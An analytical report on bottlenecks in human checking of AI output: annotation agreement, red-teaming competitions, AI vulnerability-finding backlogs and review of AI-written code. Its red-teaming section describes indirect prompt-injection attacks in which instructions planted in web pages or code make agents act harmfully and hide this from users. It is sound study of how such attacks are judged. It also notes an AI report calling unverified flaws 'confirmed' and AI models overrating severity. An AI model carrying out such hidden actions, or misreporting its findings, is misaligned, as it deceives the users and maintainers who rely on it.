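The HealthBench data suggest that physicians recruited in similar ways are fairly interchangeable. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being generally stricter than others. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, including how each physician responded to it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians cut the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern at NeurIPS, where reviewers' general leniency was the smallest part of the variation in scores.

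Difficulty seems to matter more. Physicians agreed most about clearly good answers and split more often on borderline ones, though this is partly built into the measure, since an answer that everyone passes has no disagreement. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about two and a half times the odds of a split. Physicians did not split more often on cases where medicine has no settled answer than on cases without uncertainty. A company might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving reviewers more information about a case, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

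*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the pool constant. Annotators read sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, they identified the topics each sentence commented on, such as food or service, and labeled each comment positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that referred to the topic. The researchers measured the overlap between annotators' answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

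| Annotators | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 87 | 72 |
| Crowdworkers, three per sentence | 79 | 32 |
| Students, three per sentence | 63 | 51 |
| Five runs of one AI model | 97 | 90 |

The experts' two figures are the most informative because the same two people produced both. The researchers got the experts' labels for the easier task by removing the marked words from their labels for the harder one. The experts' agreement fell by 15 points when the marked words had to match too. The crowdworkers' agreement fell by 47 points, but different people did the two tasks.

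No published project seems to have varied both difficulty and pool size while keeping recruitment, training and pay the same. The available evidence suggests that difficulty affects agreement but gives little reason to think that pool size does by itself. It can't rule out a small effect of size, especially in companies that relax their hiring standards to grow.

### Training time as a limit

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what it takes to build a skilled team. They wanted captions of about 400 words that precisely described a video's people, setting, movement and camera work. An AI model drafted each caption, a trained person critiqued its mistakes, and the model revised it. A reviewer then checked the result.

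More than 600 people with experience in film, games or similar work applied. About 20 wrote captions, and about eight of those became reviewers. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test videos. Cen and colleagues call this training the project's largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

Captioning took about 15 minutes per video, so 4,000 videos took about 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each of 20 captioners. If a trainee spent ten hours a week on the project, the training would take 65 to 130 hours, so a typical captioner would have spent more time training than captioning.

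Training costs per video would fall if the same people stayed to caption more videos. Long training is therefore a bigger problem for marketplaces that start and cancel projects at short notice, and for AI companies whose tasks change with every new model. Cen and colleagues suggest that AI systems that help people write critiques could shorten the training, but they did not test this.

The pay scheme gave reviewers a reason to look for mistakes, because they earned more when they had more to correct. Captioners earned a base of $30 for a set of ten videos, with a $5 bonus if every task was at least 90% accurate and deductions if any task fell to 70% or below.

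| Captioner's lowest accuracy on a task | Captioner's pay | Reviewer's pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or above | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 70% or below | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 50% or below | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 30% or below | $15 | $35 | $50 |

The total was always $50, so poor work moved money from the captioner to the reviewer without costing the project more. This gave reviewers an incentive to invent mistakes, so captioners could appeal, and managers checked reviewers' work at random. Reviewers who made major errors had to redo the batch and were suspended after three such incidents.

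The extra layer of review was valuable. Cen and colleagues trained one AI model on critiques from before the reviewers' check and another on the checked versions. The first picked the better of two captions 73% of the time, and the second 90%. They did not compare the bonuses with flat pay, so a skilled second reader might have brought the same improvement without bonuses. High wages don't explain the improvement, since even a captioner with the full bonus earned about $14 an hour at 15 minutes a video, roughly what TELUS Digital offered for rating search content. Careful selection and long training probably mattered more.

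### Standards that drift

Even a small team can become less consistent over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labeled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The team stayed the same size throughout, so a change in size can't have caused the fall.

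The researchers found no sign that harder tweets caused the fall in agreement, at least as measured by length or by how clearly software recognised the language. Working speed didn't explain it either, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. But two of the three students gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which might mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

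The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The gaps lengthened as the term went on and coursework built up, and the last batch took a month.

The short gaps came mostly from the early batches, when the students had just finished training and discussing their disagreements. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together. The students were told to work independently and the software hid the others' labels, but it could not stop them from talking. The short gaps are therefore weak evidence that teams should label items at the same time, even though doing so would cost nothing extra. A fair test would randomly assign some tweets to simultaneous labelling,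 with the students in separate rooms.

By contrast, agreement rose between the two experts in Donhauser and colleagues' study, who discussed their disagreements after every batch and refined the guidelines. Their agreement on the harder task went from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the fifth. The tasks and people differ too much for the two studies to prove that calibration prevents drift, but together they suggest that a single round of training at the start may not be enough. A single overall figure can also mislead. The Setswana project's overall kappa was 0.76, which is usually labelled excellent, even though agreement was much lower by the end.

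### Open pools and pasted answers

Large open pools let companies collect labels quickly. Donhauser and colleagues' crowdworkers finished each study within two days, whereas students took several weeks. Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence. But the crowdworkers often marked too many words or broke a phrase into pieces. Two of the students misread the instructions and gave a neutral label to every topic that a sentence did not mention, which accounts for much of the students' low agreement on the easier task. The researchers then added a warning to the crowdworkers' version of the instructions.

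To test how much these differences mattered, the researchers trained AI models on each group's labels and compared the models' answers with the experts'. The source of the labels hardly mattered for the easier task. On the harder one, the best model scored 71 when trained on labels checked by an expert, 69 on students' labels, 66 on AI labels and 65 on crowdworkers' labels. The AI and crowdworker labels were thus almost equally useful for training this model, even though the crowdworkers had agreed with one another far less than the repeated AI runs did. For another model, the AI labels were clearly better than the crowdworkers'. The expert started from existing labels, so the study doesn't show what expert labelling from scratch would cost.

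Some contributors to open pools are unqualified or dishonest. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had struggled with spam and unqualified contributors in 2023 and early 2024, in a programme meant to provide experts for Google. Scale disputed the report. Such accounts show that fraud can get past a large company's checks, but they do not establish how common it is.

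Crowdworkers sometimes use AI to do their work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. A follow-up that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and blocking copy and paste roughly halved that share.

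Those rates are three years old and come from writing tasks, in which pasting an AI answer saves a lot of effort. The rate for judging tasks could be lower, or higher now that AI models are much better and more widely used. Donhauser and colleagues banned outside help but could not rule out that students or crowdworkers used AI anyway.

Answers pasted from an AI model are particularly hard to detect by measuring agreement between workers. On the harder task, five runs of the same AI model had an agreement of 90, against 32 for crowdworkers. If several workers secretly consulted one model, their agreement would rise, but a majority vote would not correct the mistakes they shared. Planting errors that the model is known to miss would be a better test.

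Careful selection can reduce these problems, but it requires experts at every step. In GDPval, experts reviewed each task an average of five times before anyone used it, and graders had to justify their choices in detail. These steps make careless or faked work easier to spot. Another option is to use AI openly. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. This makes it a cheap substitute for human graders in many comparisons, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider it a full replacement.

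### What projects leave unreported

Outsiders often can't tell which precautions an annotation project took. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90% of tasks, but information on annotator training for only 19%. Researchers released their annotation guidelines for 34% of tasks. Studies in which people judged the output of AI models reported less about quality control than studies that built datasets.

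A missing detail doesn't mean that a project skipped the step. The model may also have overlooked some details, though it agreed with the final human labels about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist that asked researchers for this information. For most of these tasks, a reader who sees a low agreement rate therefore can't tell whether the question was hard or the annotators were untrained.

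## Red teams and the checking of their findings

Red teaming involves attacking an AI model and judging the results, and only the attacking is easy to share among many people. Thousands of strangers can try at once, without speaking to each other, to make a model reveal private data or obey an instruction hidden in an email, for example. Someone then has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, whether it is new and how serious it is. Those verdicts are comparable only if the judges share one definition of success, and nobody can tell whether a finding is new without knowing what others have found. Organisers of large competitions now leave most verdicts to software. In ordinary computer security, where AI finds flaws in existing programs, human checking has fallen far behind.

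### From crowdworkers to online competitions

In a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days, according to the organisers' report, which OODA Loop quotes. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that they held 17,469 conversations, or only about eight each. The challenges had fixed scores, such as 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a group of people, according to KQED. Fixed challenges give judges a stated goal to check, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the same weakness before. A later DEF CON exercise, which a prizewinner describes for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made novelty part of the standard by asking for flaws missing from the model's published documentation.

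An earlier study shows how much people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 crowdworkers. The attackers rated their success from 0 to 4 and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. The researchers then had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations, under 3% of the total. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Without the attacker's rating, it rose to 0.55.

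The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable. They also doubted whether crowdworkers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or chemistry, which a more precise definition would not fix. The researchers paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some workers reused a template with a word or two changed. These near-duplicates count as separate attacks even though they test almost the same thing.

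Gray Swan, a security company, has since run much larger competitions with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. At two minutes per attempt, one person would have needed 60,000 hours, or 33 working years, to judge them all. Automated judges instead gave the initial verdicts, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute heard appeals.

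Appeals probably corrected wrongly rejected attacks more often than wrongly accepted ones, because attackers had a reason to appeal when they lost a prize but not when a failed attempt passed. The researchers applied a stricter AI judge before they built a test set from the successful attacks. They took at most five attacks for each pairing of a model with a harmful behaviour, which limited the set to 44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840, and ended up with 4,700. The test set is much smaller than the 62,000 recorded successes mostly because of this limit, so its size doesn't show that the other attacks were invalid.

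*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in material such as web pages and code. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of 271,588 attempts, about a quarter, and the judges accepted 8,648 of those.

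In most scenarios an attack had to pass two automated judges. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the model's reply hid this from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The researchers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, which software can do easily by comparing digital fingerprints, but this method would miss a copy with one changed word. They later found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that had succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Someone measuring how often models fail would count all 63, but a developer fixing the weakness might treat them as a single finding.

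### Do more attackers bring diminishing returns?

Organisers of three of these exercises recorded enough to calculate successes per participant.

| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Successes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | About 13,600, by attackers' own ratings | 42 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 19 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 31 |

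The larger Gray Swan competition had about four times as many participants as the smaller one and seven times as many successes. Its attackers succeeded 34 times per 1,000 attempts, compared with 32 in the smaller one. These rates show no sign of diminishing returns, but the two competitions had different models, tasks and prizes. The 2022 figure is even less comparable because the attackers judged their own attempts.

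Better evidence comes from within the smaller competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. For some models, the success rate rose for a while, possibly because people had found an effective method and reused it. However, the researchers measured the effect of extra attempts, not extra people. In the 2022 study, about 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the other 274 averaged 28. A few people also dominated the later competition. Recruiting another hundred people may therefore add little, unless one of them is unusually skilled or persistent.

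The returns from further attacks look different if only new kinds of failure count. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, succeeded about 1,670 times, and in all 37 scenarios of the main competition. After the first success in a scenario, later ones could reveal new methods but not another scenario in which the model was vulnerable. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only about 60 times, in 13 scenarios, so more attacks might still have succeeded in new scenarios.

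A red team can keep producing valid findings at a steady rate while new ones become scarce. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each successful attack hits one at random. The first 100 successes will reveal about 63 different weaknesses, and the next 100 only about 23 more. The judges have just as many attacks to check in the second batch, but most are duplicates. Real weaknesses vary in difficulty, so the easy ones would produce even more duplicates and the hard ones would take longer to appear.

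### A growing queue of software flaws

Software vulnerabilities are better documented after discovery, because companies track many of them until someone publishes a fix. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic released its Mythos model.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to that model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a running count. Each flaw starts as a *candidate*, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. Outside security firms review candidates, and each program's maintainers receive reports and have to repair the flaws.

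The May figures below come from a copy of the dashboard that Anthropic published, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). In the middle column, the review figures are for 26 August and come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The candidate count in that column is the one Garrity gave on 8 September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

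| | 22 May | Late August to early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |

Over the summer, review roughly kept pace with discovery, so the backlog barely changed. It then grew by about 10,000 candidates in two months, as discovery accelerated and the firms slowed from reviewing about 32 candidates a day to about 20. At that slower rate, clearing the November backlog would take more than four years even if Anthropic's models found nothing else. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" its findings.

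Duplicate findings have become common too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, over a fifth of all entries. Some of the rise may reflect late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, but several groups also now search the same programs with similar tools. VulnCheck describes one case in which another company found and helped fix a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Delay can therefore create extra checking work, because the longer a flaw waits in a queue, the more likely someone else is to find it.

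### Confirming a flaw and repairing it

In November, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger and counted only 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The first figure understates the repairs because it covers only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 for which maintainers had published a fix, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Neither figure includes repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own software. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and used its review to advertise its products.

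Even 629 repairs are few compared with 5,087 reports, but many of those reports were recent. By May, maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports they had received and patched 6%. By November, they had acknowledged 71% and patched 12%. The drop in the share acknowledged suggests that maintainers were struggling to answer new reports, though some may not have had time to reply yet.

The two delays need different remedies. More reviewers could confirm flaws faster, but someone who understands the program still has to design a repair, test it and get users to install it. Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and patched about three. If Anthropic had doubled its outside reviewers without helping maintainers, most of the extra reports would probably have waited for repair. In May, Anthropic named the human capacity to triage, report and patch flaws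 as the bottleneck.

Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For reports made from January 2027, the usual wait will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for long protects users less than it used to. The company says it will include a patch where possible and agree a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. It also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day deadline but had not been disclosed.

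### When the checking moves to volunteers

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have received large numbers of both fake and real reports. Their bug bounty paid outsiders for finding flaws, and it attracted AI-written reports from people hoping for a reward. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that the project received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026. The project ended the bounty that month and moved reports to GitHub, a code-sharing site, without rewards, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

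curl continued to receive many reports after it stopped paying for them. Anthropic says open-source maintainers now receive high-quality reports, whereas most used to be worthless. Better reports can take longer to check because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* recounts that an AI report on curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, a word that amused Stenberg because the AI itself had done the confirming. After hours of checking, the team was left with one low-severity flaw. On 26 October, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public issues. Cornelißen attributes the change to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, so Anthropic's model was not solely responsible.

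VulnCheck gives a rare count of verdicts on a later set of Anthropic's reports. Of 34 reports on curl, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Only six of the 25 assessed reports, or 24%, described a vulnerability by curl's standard.

That percentage and the 94.2% of candidates that outside firms judged valid measure different things. Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. It also covers only about 17% of all candidates, and curl is one carefully examined project. A reviewer can correctly confirm that a program misbehaves while its maintainer correctly decides that no attacker could exploit it. Severity ratings also differ. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

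Anthropic has responded to its review backlog with OSS Scanner, an optional service that sends reports to maintainers before any human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner but take on the checking that security firms would otherwise do. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and it warns that these may include false positives.

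### How much checking can software remove?

Automated checks may well solve the problem of verifying red teams' findings when success is an observable event. If an attack is supposed to make an AI agent unlock a door, a program can look for the unlock command and apply the same test to millions of attempts. Similarly, if a reported bug causes a reproducible crash, a maintainer can run the test case instead of following an argument about the code.

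Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that sends only findings with a traceable demonstration of the flaw. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is about eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so a lighter load on maintainers doesn't obviously explain the higher repair rate. But the service's figures come from Cornelißen, and its reports may have been older or easier to act on.

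AI systems don't always repeat their mistakes, so each test case needs several runs. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models and found that many didn't work every time. If an attack works half the time, three reruns will all fail 12.5% of the time, and a judge who stopped there would discard a real weakness. Software can easily repeat the test many more times than most human teams could.

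Judging the content of a response is harder to automate. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) compared verdicts on 100 responses from early chatbots. Its human judges were four of the researchers, who worked in one session from a shared list of harms. The kappa values here are rough estimates from the published percentages.

| Judges | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 83% | 0.60 |
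| GPT-4 with people | 81% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, with people | 78% | 0.44 |

GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, and today's models are far more capable. But GPT-4 counted 66% of the attacks as successful, while Llama Guard, another automated judge, counted 77%. Switching from GPT-4 to Llama Guard would therefore have raised the measured success rate by 11 percentage points without any change in the chatbot.

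*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 red-teaming papers and found that they often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. When the researchers gave eight automated evaluators the same outputs, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two kinds of attack, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are. Dziemian and colleagues based their language-model judge's passing score on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

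Small error rates can also matter a lot when most attempts fail. Suppose an automated judge recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. If it judged every attempt in a competition where 3% succeed, about 40% of the attacks it accepted would be failures. If attackers first selected their best attempts, and 13% of those were real successes, that share would fall to about 12%. Asking attackers to choose what they submit is therefore an easy way to triage attempts, at least when they have no incentive to submit everything.

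Human reviewers could then focus on checking samples of accepted and rejected attacks and on judging severity. For software flaws, the 94.2% rate suggests this would save a lot of work, since outside firms currently review about 17 candidates for each one they reject. The saving would be smaller if the firms have been reviewing the most promising candidates first. Maintainers would still have to decide which of the remaining flaws matter, and curl's maintainers rejected most of the reports they settled.

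## Human review of AI-written code

Most software teams check changes to a program before adopting them, and AI now writes many of those changes. A programmer or an AI agent submits a set of edits as a *pull request*, usually with a short description of what they do and why. Colleagues look at the added and deleted lines, comment on them and ask for revisions. Once someone approves the pull request, the team can merge it into the main copy of the program.

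Code review is now the best-measured case of people checking AI output. Platforms such as GitHub record when each pull request arrived, who reviewed it, what they wrote and when they approved it. Companies also adopted AI coding tools at different times, so economists can compare firms that had the tools with firms that did not yet have them. The records show that AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software, and that pull requests now wait much longer for approval. It is less clear whether reviewers still catch as many mistakes.

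### Much more code, a little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who began using AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each one with a developer who had been about equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They went back a year because many people who don't seem to use AI today are using it privately.

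Agents that write and edit code alongside a developer, such as Claude Code run locally, raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but raised releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes, by only 20%. The pattern is similar for the combined effect of autocomplete, local agents and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
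|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Review by colleagues can explain only part of this gap. With local agents, lines of code rose to 8.4 times their earlier level but pull requests to only 1.65 times, so most of the gap arises before colleagues see the code. Developers may discard much of the code or put more of it into each pull request. Review could account for some of the remaining fall, from 1.65 for pull requests to 1.2 for releases, but someone also has to decide when a new version is worth releasing.

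Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI makes code 10% cheaper relative to human effort, teams will use only about 2.5% more code per hour of effort.

A simple version of such a model shows why unlimited code brings only a limited gain. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort and Y the finished output. If code and effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, then

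Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. When X and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.26. More code than that makes almost no difference because the first term is already close to zero, so output has a ceiling of about 1.26. Doubling human effort would double the ceiling to 2.52. Different weights would move the ceiling, but any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling.

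AI could also speed up the human stages, so the ceiling is not permanent. The researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school. But faster review would not guarantee more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

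### A longer queue

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review inside companies more directly. The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and compared firms that adopted AI agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The November version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these estimates from it:

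| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Review labour rose by almost exactly as much as lines of code, so reviewers seem to have spent about as long on each line as before. Labour per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 = 1.06), far less than the time to approval did, so most of the extra delay was probably spent waiting for a reviewer to become free or for the author to make revisions. Queueing models predict this when a busy team gets slightly busier.

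With more pull requests arriving and each one waiting longer, the number awaiting approval rises by a factor of

1.357 × 1.561 = 2.12

so a typical firm would have about twice as many open at any moment. This matters because two open changes to the same program can conflict. Twice as many open changes form roughly four times as many pairs. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee's team had several pull requests open that depended on one another, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do. Code review therefore has some of the consistency cost that Gunther's model calls b.

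Chen and Stratton's comparison relies on the assumption that early adopters would otherwise have developed much like later ones. That is plausible, because legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others. But a firm might also buy AI agents just as it starts a push for more output, which would make the agents look more productive than they are. The estimates have also changed. The August version, with data up to March, put the rise in pull requests at 23% and found no significant increase in completed tasks. Agents may have improved since then, or engineers may use them more, but the set of firms also changed.

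### Why hiring helps slowly

Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. The two figures add up to 100%, so the second may instead be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. Either way, firms rely heavily on reviewers who know the code, and newly hired engineers do not know it yet.

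Suppose only four engineers know a company's payment system, and each can spend ten hours a week reviewing changes to it. Those changes used to take 32 hours a week to review. If that rises by 43.4%, to about 46 hours, the queue will grow without limit, even if the company employs a hundred other programmers.

Suppose the company hires two people for the payment system. With AI agents, they can submit code in their first week, which adds six hours of review, and their questions take up another four hours of the existing engineers' time. The four existing engineers now have 40 hours for 56 hours of work. If the new hires can review code after six months, the team will have 60 hours for about 52 hours of work. Hiring eventually solves the problem but makes it worse first, much as Brooks described for late software projects.

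AI may also leave fewer people familiar with the code. Writing a change used to teach its author how that part of the program worked. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, and 26% said they had become less common. Some 62% agreed that their reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author. A company that hires more engineers but lets agents write most of the code could end up with few additional people who understand the program.

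Choosing reviewers who know the code may be partly a habit, however. Engineers often choose who reviews their code, and software that suggests reviewers may favour people who have worked on the same files. Chen and Stratton's figure shows who reviewed the code, but not how well someone unfamiliar with it would have done. AI can also explain unfamiliar code. Of the survey respondents who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their reading, and some interviewees relied on it more in parts of the program they did not know. If such explanations are reliable, a company could use many more of its engineers as reviewers.

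Developers seemed to find adding people less useful than improving submissions. The survey asked which two measures had helped most, out of those that respondents had used or seen used. By a rough calculation from the published shares, about two-thirds of those with experience of self-review before submission chose it. The share was slightly higher for giving reviewers more context on the author's intent, and about a third for assigning more people or hours. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure the effect on delays or mistakes.

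### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulated software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the first case.

As in Demirer and colleagues' model, the levelling off occurs because extra code adds little when people cannot check it. The higher figure holds only if coding keeps improving rapidly and review keeps up, and firms might run into other limits first, such as deciding what to build. That figure is better understood as an estimate of how much review could matter than as a forecast.

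Woodruff worries that the size of the gap will encourage companies to weaken review. A firm could shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand. It could also shorten them by letting software approve more changes without adequate checks, but that could cause rework later.

### Are reviewers still catching mistakes?

Chen and Stratton's results suggest that review remained effective as the workload grew. Firms produced over a third more pull requests, but reviewers commented more on each change, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. The economists' model also implies that incoming changes had worsened, so reviewers were probably sending more of them back.

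This contradicts a common view among engineers and companies that sell tools to software teams. Two days before he discussed the new results, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the increased volume of code by approving it as a formality, and that teams using AI release software that breaks more often. He had based the first claim on vendor studies and on teams he had seen. After reading the paper, he accepted that the typical firm reviews more carefully.

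He was probably right to change his mind about typical firms in the sample. The paper follows firms before and after adoption and has a comparison group, while a vendor of AI review tools has a commercial interest in showing that human review is failing. Jellyfish is also a vendor, but Chen and Stratton say it checked their manuscript only for confidential information.

The result is still weaker than it may sound. As Woodruff notes, companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than others. Bug reports are also a poor measure of serious failures, and the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which then required senior approval for all AI-generated code. Some faults in code from mid-2026 may not have been found by August.

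Newman and colleagues got less reassuring results when they surveyed developers about how often they encountered various problems compared with before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The team merged a change before the respondent could review it | 19% | 14% |
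| The pull request lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The difference for unreviewed merges was not statistically significant, so the survey offers little support for the claim that they have become more common. But many developers thought their own reviews had become shallower. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way most people viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the change.

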